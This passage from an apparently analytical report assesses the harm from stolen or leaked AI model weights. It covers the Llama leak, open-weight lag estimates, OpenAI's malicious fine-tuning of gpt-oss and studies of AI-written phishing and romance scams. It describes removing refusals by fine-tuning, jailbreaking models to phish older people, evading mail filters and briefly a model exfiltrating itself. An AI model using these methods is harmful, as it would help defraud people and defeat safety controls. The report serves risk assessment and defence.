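The gap between lawful and criminal users may also be narrower than this suggests. If the developer sells access to the model, defenders can keep buying it, and would miss only the uses that require having the weights. Hugging Face's experience suggests that lacking the weights can matter in an emergency. Defenders might also have a good enough open-weight model, or the developer might permit them to use the leaked copies. The gap would be widest for a model that the developer had never released, because criminals could download it while lawful users could not even buy access.

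### Why people steal weights, and whether they would publish them

Whether a theft stays secret depends largely on what the thief wants. Banerjee gives a list of motives in his post on stealing weights, which he describes as hastily written. They include misuse, resale, early access to an unreleased model and ideology. (He also considers a model that copies itself out of its developer's control, in which case there is no human thief.)

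A thief who wants the model for misuse has good reason to keep the theft secret. Banerjee considers groups that would fine-tune away the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. Publishing the weights would help their victims prepare and give their rivals the same model.

Resale also works best in secret, since nobody will pay much for something they can download. Banerjee thinks some governments might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, and assumes that the only buyers would be countries trying to build the most advanced AI themselves. But he doubts the weights would be worth that much, because open-weight models may be close behind and a buyer could not profit from selling access. One of his readers complained that some entries on the list were reasons not to steal weights, which seems right where profit is the motive. A sale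 would also create another holder, who might resell or leak the weights, so the theft might not stay secret.

Ordinary criminals already make money from stolen AI, but mostly by stealing access rather than weights. They hijack someone else's account or server and use the model, or sell access to it, while the victim pays. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Symantec on the reason: "Running a model always costs someone money". The hijackers also stay anonymous and avoid account bans, two of the main advantages of having the weights. 林 cites research from Google and its security firm Mandiant that puts the cost of such fraud at up to $100,000 in a single day.

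Fireworks AI believes that its intruders wanted to sell this kind of access, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. If so, they may have had little interest in the weights they reached. A gang that stole weights would have to find and pay for the chips to run them, an expense that LLMjacking avoids.

A thief who wants early access to an unreleased model would lose that advantage by publishing it. Of the motives listed, only ideology clearly favours publication. Banerjee imagines "open-source-obsessed hacktivists" who post a model because they think everyone should have it. He thinks attackers with few resources are very unlikely to succeed in stealing one, and worries much more about states.

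He may be too confident about that, given how cheaply three researchers got into OpenAI's systems in 2026, though they did not reach its weights. An ideological thief also need not break in. The people who leaked Llama and the Mistral model apparently either had lawful access to the weights or got them from someone who did. An employee who believes that a company should not keep a powerful model to itself would have similar access.

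Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish a frontier model they stole from the United States, because revealing the theft would harm them diplomatically. If a state published the model or offered access to it, the developer could easily recognise it, for instance by trying a secret phrase planted during training. He also points out that developers would tighten their security after a theft, so a thief might get only one chance, though Banerjee would not be surprised if there were many. Publishing the model would alert the developer to look for the way in, which would otherwise stay open.

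However, a secret phrase proves only whose model it is, not who stole it, and a state could post the weights anonymously or through an invented group of activists. A state might also want to harm the developer. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft can imperil a developer's business, and publication would damage that business more surely than secret use, since customers could then get the model elsewhere. This might appeal to a government with too few chips to make much use of the model, but a government with plenty of chips would be giving the model to its own rivals and to criminals at home. Banerjee's expectation therefore seems sound for the states best able to use a stolen model, but less so for others.

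### The Llama leak of 2023

Meta announced the first Llama large language model on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on every task in a set of 20, and Google's PaLM on all but two. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial research could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The licence ruled out commercial use to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to Meta's announcement, quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

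The arrangement lasted about a week before someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan on 3 March. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy for the owner to remove. The same day, somebody proposed adding the link to the instructions on Meta's Llama page on GitHub. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but defended the policy of sharing models with researchers.

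Meta then tried to get the copies removed. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to take them down. Hugging Face complied, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository called llama-dl, which contained a script for downloading the weights from another site. So many users had copied the repository that GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories.

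Even that success was temporary, because the user behind llama-dl filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material, and GitHub restored it, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site restores disputed material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court. Meta does not appear to have done so, and whether copyright covers a model's weights went untested.

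Others had meanwhile started building on Llama. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running the model, which later became the core of most software for running language models on one's own computer. Researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest Llama to follow instructions, at modest cost. As academics, they were eligible to get the weights from Meta, so Alpaca is not good evidence of what the leak made possible. Llama.cpp is better evidence, because anyone with a copy of Llama from any source could use it, and Gerganov could share it freely since it contained no weights. The legal risk that would deter a bank or a university evidently did not stop hobbyists from experimenting.

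On 6 June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the "leak" of its Llama model (the full letter is in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, published by Hawley's office). They put "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have known that a model it let researchers download would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what risks it had assessed, and whether it had considered giving them access through an API instead. They accepted that openness helps outsiders find and fix weaknesses, and that a few large companies might otherwise dominate AI. But they feared spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and said that Llama would write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

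The letter contains little evidence that anyone had used Llama to do serious harm. Three months after the leak, the senators cited people who had used Llama to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also mentioned that Alpaca's public chatbot had gone offline after giving false information and troubling answers. Their more serious examples involved other products. People had made sexual deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, and had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and financial fraud.

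After Llama leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). He may have been partly right. An email does not normally show which model wrote it, and no provider had logs of how people used their copies of Llama. The lack of documented harm is therefore only modest evidence that little occurred.

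Lawful users soon had little reason to want the leaked weights, because Meta released a better model. On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the torrent appeared, it published Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. Meta (2024) told the US Copyright Office that it had released Llama 3 in the same way in April 2024.

### Why Llama is a poor guide to a theft in 2026

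The first Llama could do much less than a frontier model of 2026. It could handle 2,048 tokens at a time (a few pages of text), while Kimi K3 can handle about a million. Meta had trained it to continue a text but not to follow instructions. Someone could have used it to write a scam letter, but hardly to break into a company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. It probably is some evidence for models as weak as the first Llama, but it is much weaker evidence for models that can do things no earlier open-weight model could.

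Llama was also not far ahead of the models people could already use. ChatGPT was already public when Llama leaked, and OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 later that month. A criminal with Llama gained privacy and fewer refusals, but not much ability. A thief who took the best closed model of 2026, or one still in development, might have abilities that nobody else could get without a provider's controls.

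A published frontier model, however, would spread less readily among hobbyists and petty criminals than Llama did because of its size, at least until someone made a smaller version that kept the abilities those users wanted. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest Llama took up about 33 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a single accelerator, and the smallest took up less than 4, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 has about 43 times as many parameters as the largest Llama and needs a cluster.

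The consequences of a leak also depend on who owns the model. Meta was not selling access to Llama and was willing to publish its successor. A company whose income depends on a closed model would have far more reason to sue people who used the stolen copies, and far less reason to follow the leak with an open release. Lawful users might then have to wait for another developer to publish something as good, while criminals used the stolen model.

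## Measuring the added risk against what is already available

Whether a leak does much harm depends on what the people who get the model could already do without it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools already available. It differs from uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with a model than without it. A stolen model might give a novice a lot of uplift but add almost no marginal risk if a free model would have helped just as much.

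In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. Some of them worked at companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but nothing in the method favours release. They designed it for deliberate releases, but most of it applies equally to theft.

1. Name the threat. The assessor describes the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that person is and what resources they have. "Cybercrime" is too broad, because finding flaws in software and writing malware are different threats.
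2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing certain images.
4. Look for evidence that the model makes things worse. It may only repeat what is on Wikipedia, or existing filters may catch what it produces. But it may also make something new possible, or produce so much harmful material that the police cannot keep up.
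5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, including with AI tools of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They judged those six insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

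Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded at this with open models, attackers had already used automated tools for years, and defenders could run the same tools first. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but someone can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and share the tuned model with people who have no skill. Many of these generators run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible.

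The February 2024 judgement about software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The theft of a frontier model would undermine the first assumption, because the thief would have the same tool as the best-equipped defenders.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot cover unforeseen dangers. Leaving out the benefits matters less for a theft, which offers lawful users little. Assessors often neglect to describe the attacker. Zhang proposes doing so by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The added risk can depend heavily on the attacker, because a model that greatly helps a lone amateur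 may add nothing for an intelligence service.

### What to compare a leaked model with

The closest comparison for a stolen or published model is the best open-weight model. Both are free of a provider's controls, so they differ mostly in ability. A fair test would use the open-weight model as an attacker would, with its refusals removed and good tools attached.

Attackers can also pay for access to a closed model. If the stolen model is already available this way, the thief gains only freedom from the provider's controls. The easier those controls are to get around, the less the theft adds, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe. If the stolen model is unreleased, the theft gives attackers a stronger model than any they could pay to use.

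Comparing a leaked model with a search engine alone would exaggerate what the leak adds, because almost anyone who can search the web today can also use a capable model. The comparison would instead measure what AI in general adds. Search engines were a natural baseline when people worried that chatbots would give out dangerous facts. Kapoor and colleagues note that open language models can give accurate information about germs that cause pandemics, but that the same information is on the internet.

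An attacker might also recruit a human expert. A government that already employs such experts would mainly gain speed from a stolen model, but someone who could not find or trust an expert might gain an ability they could not get any other way.

For a given attacker, then:

added ability = ability with the leaked model − ability with the best alternative

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker would succeed at some task 60 per cent of the time with the leaked model, 45 per cent with an open-weight model, 40 per cent through a hosted account that sometimes refuses, and 10 per cent with only a search engine. The leak adds 15 percentage points, because the attacker could already have used the open-weight model. A study that compared the leaked model only with a search engine would put the increase at 50 points. Studies that choose different alternatives will get different answers,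 and Zhang notes that shared baselines are often difficult to establish.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-weight lag, the time until open-weight models match the abilities of a given closed model, sets how long a stolen copy stays ahead.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model available, found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since then.

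The significance test favours open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

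Epoch counts the lag from the day the closed frontier moved ahead of the open-weight model, so the lag can be shorter than the time a thief would have had the matched closed model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The closed frontier had therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level at least five months before that model appeared, but someone who stole GPT-5 on its release day would have had it for more than eight months by then.

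The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares release dates directly, which is closer to what a thief would care about. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested only computer-security skills. It reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

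The four-month and seven-month figures come from different tests of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

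AISI considers the simulated network weaker evidence because it has only a few such tests. The network also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may slightly underestimate them.

It also warns that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in ability it had seen. Any measured lag has this limit, because researchers can measure it only for closed models that open-weight ones have already matched, while a thief would prefer a model that open-weight ones have not yet matched.

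Other measurements from 2026 range from about three to eight months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks from five fields and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. AISI had found the same model only five months behind on its short security tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trail by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

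In the most recent figures, from 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Open-weight models may even lead on individual tests. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

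An openly available model can be only slightly behind the best closed models on average and still lack a particular dangerous ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but places Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best closed models. In one test, models had to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw. The most serious kind lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 wrote an exploit of this kind in none of the 41 cases, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. An attacker who needed that ability would gain a lot from a stolen closed model, however close Kimi K3 came on other tests.

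The published lags are probably too short. Epoch points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so part of the frontier is missing from the data.

### A simple model of the time window

The lag can be turned into a rough estimate of harm. Suppose a closed model leaks and open-weight models match it L months later. Let h₁ be the harm in a given month with the leak, and h₀ the harm there would have been in that month without it. Then:

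added harm = the sum of (h₁ − h₀) over the L months

After L months, people could do the same harm with a free model, so the leak adds nothing more.

Attackers also need time to get a stolen model running and work out how to use it. If this takes *a* months, the effective window is *L* − *a*, or zero if *a* is longer than *L*. If the leak adds a constant amount of harm *d* in each month of the window, the total added harm is *d* × (*L* − *a*).

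The table uses AISI's lag of four to seven months and an adoption time of two months. The two months are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how long attackers would take to adopt a stolen frontier model.

| When the theft happens | Lag L (months) | Effective window L − a (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Three months after release | 1 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| On release day | 4 to 7 | 2 to 5 |
| Six months before release | 10 to 13 | 8 to 11 |

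If the leak led to ten extra successful attacks a month (another invented figure), a theft on release day would add 20 to 50 attacks, and a theft six months earlier would add 80 to 110. The result for a released model depends heavily on both inputs. If adoption took four months instead of two, the release-day window would shrink to between zero and three months.

L − a is a low estimate of the window because it assumes that attackers could switch to the free model on the day it appeared. If they needed b months to adopt that model too, the window would be L − a + b. A free model usually comes with instructions, and hosting companies are ready to run it, so b is probably shorter than a. If the two were equal, the window would last the full L months but start later.

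In practice, d would not be constant either. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has similar abilities. If a thief published the weights, the harm per month might fall as defenders fixed the most serious flaws. If the theft stayed secret, the harm would probably fall more slowly, though a thief working alone would probably attack fewer targets.

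The model works best for frequent harms such as fraud. For a rare catastrophe, the expected harm in a month is the chance of the event in that month multiplied by the damage it would do. A two-month window might then matter a great deal even if the chance were tiny.

### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

The lag measures how long a leaked model stays ahead, but not how much harm people could do with that lead. OpenAI tried to answer part of that question for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company investigated whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in computer security. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI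 also investigated whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, which is a question about marginal risk.

For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Previously, developers had usually tested how often the released version of an open-weight model refused dangerous requests.

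They used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero while it kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For computer security, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a system or solving a puzzle to find hidden text.

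They then compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent an attacker who had got round a hosted model's safeguards. They also had scores from human experts on some of the biology tests.

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. It beat the expert baseline on written questions about making biological threats, but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

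The computer-security training made almost no difference. The model remained behind o3, and neither could complete any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly, rather than a lack of security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for instance when searching published code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

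Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field.

Their evidence for a small marginal risk is fairly good for the abilities they tested. They did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they probably understated how dangerous those already were and overstated what gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated what a better-prepared attacker could do with gpt-oss, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. The security data, for example, included no real flaws still unknown to the software's makers. Test scores also don't measure harm directly, so even this experiment gives no value for d.

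One of their side results weakens the case for mild filtering of training data. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Other research suggests that removing dangerous material more thoroughly might still help.

The reassuring result for gpt-oss would not apply to the theft of a frontier model. By July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. Someone who stole its weights would probably have had a better model than any open-weight model in the study. A developer could, however, fine-tune its closed models in the same way to find out in advance how capable a thief could make them.

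### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out the main objection to relying on marginal risk, which is that a series of open releases could raise the danger to a high or critical level even if no single release caused a clear jump. Each developer compares its model with the best one already available, finds little difference and publishes its own. That model then becomes the baseline for the next developer.

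Suppose every developer agrees not to publish a model that raises attackers' success rate by more than three percentage points over the best open-weight model. Ten successive releases that each add two points would all be allowed, and together they would raise the success rate by 20 points.

Epoch's index shows the same pattern for general ability. Qwen3 scored 145.8 in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 146.5 that December, and in 2026 Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2, GLM-5.1 149.9 and Kimi K2.6 151.6. No step was bigger than 1.8 points, well within the uncertainty of a single score, but together they add up to almost six points in nine months, about 70 per cent of the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

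Dangerous abilities show signs of a similar rise. In 2025, gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks unaided, even after malicious fine-tuning. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The networks were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

Publishing stolen weights would raise the baseline too, and by more than a typical release if the stolen model was far ahead of those already available. Other developers who wanted to publish a model could then truthfully say that criminals already had one as good. The objection also affects how to read the time-window model. Frequent open releases shorten L, which makes a theft look less harmful, but this may only mean that people can already do a lot of harm with free models.

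Kapoor and colleagues' method allows a partial answer, because the assessor can use a hypothetical baseline. For instance, the assessor could compare today's risk with the risk in a world where nobody had published a stronger model since the start of 2025. That would measure the added risk from the whole series of releases, though the assessor would have to estimate what that world was like.

Total risk may also grow more slowly than models' abilities, because defenders adapt. If companies fix software flaws as quickly as new models become able to find them, each release may do less damage than the model's abilities suggest. Kapoor and colleagues expect defences to adapt and ask assessors to allow for it. Whether defenders keep up depends on the harm, and Kapoor and colleagues report that defenders had not kept up with fake sexual images.

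A developer might also argue that withholding a model would achieve little, since a competitor will publish something similar within months. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer acts on it, the total risk keeps rising. Kapoor and colleagues say their method can show where developers and others need to coordinate but cannot make them do so.

The most practical approach is to combine marginal risk with a fixed limit. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by checking both whether the fine-tuned model reached its "High" capability threshold and whether it was ahead of other open models. Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. They want developers to set these triggers more cautiously for open-weight models, because developers cannot add controls after release.

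A fixed limit works only if developers stop when they reach it, and stopping may become harder. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. The limit does not prevent theft, but a developer can use it to decide which closed models need the strongest protection.

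## Phishing and fraud

In phishing, a fraudster poses as a person or company the recipient trusts to get them to click a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing is tailored to one person, usually with facts about their work or life. Free models already write fluent messages in many languages, so a stolen frontier model would add risk only if it did some other part of a fraud much better than they do.

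### The stages of a campaign

| Stage | What a language model can do | What else limits the criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Sort lists of people, and judge from early replies who has money and is willing to talk | Finding working addresses and phone numbers |
| Gathering facts | Search the web and summarise what it finds about each person | How much the person has made public |
| Writing | Draft, translate and vary the messages | Very little |
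| Sending | Vary the wording, so that filters cannot match it to known scams | Mail filters, blocked domains, banned accounts |
| Holding a conversation | Reply in character for days or weeks | Running costs, and victims who want to see or hear the other person |
| Cashing out | Suggest answers to a hesitant victim | Banks, fake investment sites, money laundering |

AI-written text helps messages get past filters. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) wanted to use spam from their own inboxes as a comparison, but many mail programs blocked it, often because people had already reported its text or links. A newly written message has not yet been reported. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,949 AI-written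 messages against a German university's commercial filter, which flagged one of them.

Filters can still use clues other than the quality of the writing. Czybik and colleagues note that the sender names they used would have exposed their campaign. Once defenders spot such a pattern, they can block it, and the criminals need new names and domains. Both are cheap, though. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of replacing domains at about one cent per message.

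### Experiments with written messages

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reported click rates of 69 to 79 per cent for phishing messages that people wrote using a set of expert rules, compared with 30 to 44 per cent for messages written by GPT-4.

A year later, Heiding and colleagues found no gap in click rates between phishing messages from an automated AI tool and those from human experts. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected marketing emails and did not know that anyone would track their clicks, and divided them at random into four groups of about 25. Ordinary phishing messages got 12 per cent of recipients to click, and a message by human experts got 54 per cent. The tool, which researched each person and wrote the message, also got 54 per cent without human help, and 56 per cent when a person checked its work. It found accurate and useful information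 about 88 per cent of its targets.

With groups this small, each of the high figures could easily be off by 20 points. The experts also wrote one message for their whole group, while the tool wrote a different one for each person, so the experiment does not show that AI writes as well as an expert who has studied the target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) later published the work in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, with the same 101 participants.

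*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a test, run with Reuters journalists, of AI-written phishing messages on 108 older volunteers in California. The volunteers received 268 messages in all, and twelve people (11 per cent) clicked on at least one, a rate of about 4.5 per cent per message. They knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. The test did not include messages written by people, so it shows that AI-written messages can fool older people but not that they do so more often than ordinary scams.

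The largest test of personalised phishing messages, by Czybik and colleagues, covered 7,741 staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig. They searched the web for each person's email address, and where they found something, small open-weight models summarised it and wrote a message. This took about 45 seconds and cost three cents per person. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote messages to 100 people by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and other staff got a generic message written by a person or by AI. The university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates.

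Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate. However, everyone who got a personalised message had public information linked to their address, while most people who got a generic one did not. The researchers sent generic messages to about 600 people who did have public information, and the right-hand column of the table uses only this group for its generic rates. Those rates are averages calculated from the study's breakdown by amount of public information.

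| Type of message | Click rate, all recipients | Click rate, recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | about 5% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | about 7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 24.2% | 24.2% |

Among similar people, then, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.5 to 2. That is still a large increase for three cents, although the comparison groups were small.

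The people with the most public information about them clicked least often, at 6.3 per cent. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and kept less closely to the known facts, which may have made the messages less convincing. Those people may also be more careful with email. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) points out that a message has to fit the recipient's work and avoid details that expose it as false, so extra facts can also give a criminal more to get wrong.

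In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people who rated 35 AI-written messages based on social media found the more personalised ones less suspicious. The correlation was −0.49, where −1 would mean that suspicion always fell as personalisation rose. The raters had been asked to judge emails, and someone hurrying through an inbox may behave differently.

### Long conversations

Romance-baiting scammers befriend a stranger online, build trust over weeks or months, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff found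 victims and chatted with them. This work consists largely of scripted text conversations, which a language model could take over.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could win people's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours' training in the scammers' methods, and the other was an agent built on two closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The volunteers trusted the AI more. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent installed it for the AI, compared with 18 per cent for the person.

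This evidence is striking but weak. The difference is about six people, and the human partners lacked the months of practice a real scammer has. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may just have preferred one of the apps.

A much larger experiment tested persuasion, though not fraud. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June by researchers at AISI, Oxford and other institutions, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four studies, AI or human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy questions. AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Its lead over the debaters was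 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

In the fourth study, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

Giving part of a £1 bonus to a well-known charity is very different from sending your savings to a stranger. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid for their time, whereas a fraudster first has to reach people and keep them talking. Hackenburg and colleagues list access to targets as a barrier, because platforms check who their users are.

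Two of the findings bear on fraud. First, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied had almost nothing to do with how many of the claims were false. The second finding is less worrying: AI's lead came from writing long messages full of claims almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human writer, it did no better than coached debaters. A scammer posing as a person has to write like one, which is why Gressel and colleagues made their agent add delays and small typing errors. An AI scammer might therefore be only as persuasive as a very good human one, but a gang could run hundreds of copies at once.

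The effect of the conversations on people's views shrank from about 13 points to 2 within months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The results are therefore less alarming for politics than for fraud, because a fraud victim who later changes their mind has already paid.

### Live voice and video

Scammers have always had trouble with victims who want to see them. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and at least three-quarters described the use of synthetic faces or voices, for instance in short video calls where software replaces the caller's face. Some groups use a human stand-in instead.

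There is less experimental evidence on phone scams that use artificial voices than on text scams. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested how people perceive these voices, but it used only recorded openings of calls and told participants that some of the voices were artificial. A real call can last much longer, and the victim can ask questions.

Face-swapping and voice-cloning programs are usually separate from language models, so a thief who stole a text model would not get them. The stolen model could generate a caller's lines during a call, but it would have to respond within a second or two, which favours small, fast models over very large ones. A stolen model that could listen and speak convincingly would be more useful to a fraudster.

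### What criminals are known to use

All 34 of those insiders said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish drafts, translate and suggest replies. Thirty said they reached it through software that hides the user's location. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. That fear makes sense for a hosted service but not for an open-weight model run on a group's own computers, so the groups either had not considered this or did not think it was worth the trouble.

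None of the insiders reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said cost was the main obstacle, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than API access to a model. Across all the interviews, people said senior staff took over when it was time to get the victim's money, because a mistake then could waste weeks of work.

Developers have also reported fraud committed with hosted models. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI says it has disrupted more than forty malicious networks, though some of these may not have been committing fraud. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report included fraud among the misuse the company had stopped. Such reports cannot show how many criminals use open-weight models. The insider interviews ended in 2025, before models as capable as Kimi K3 were released.

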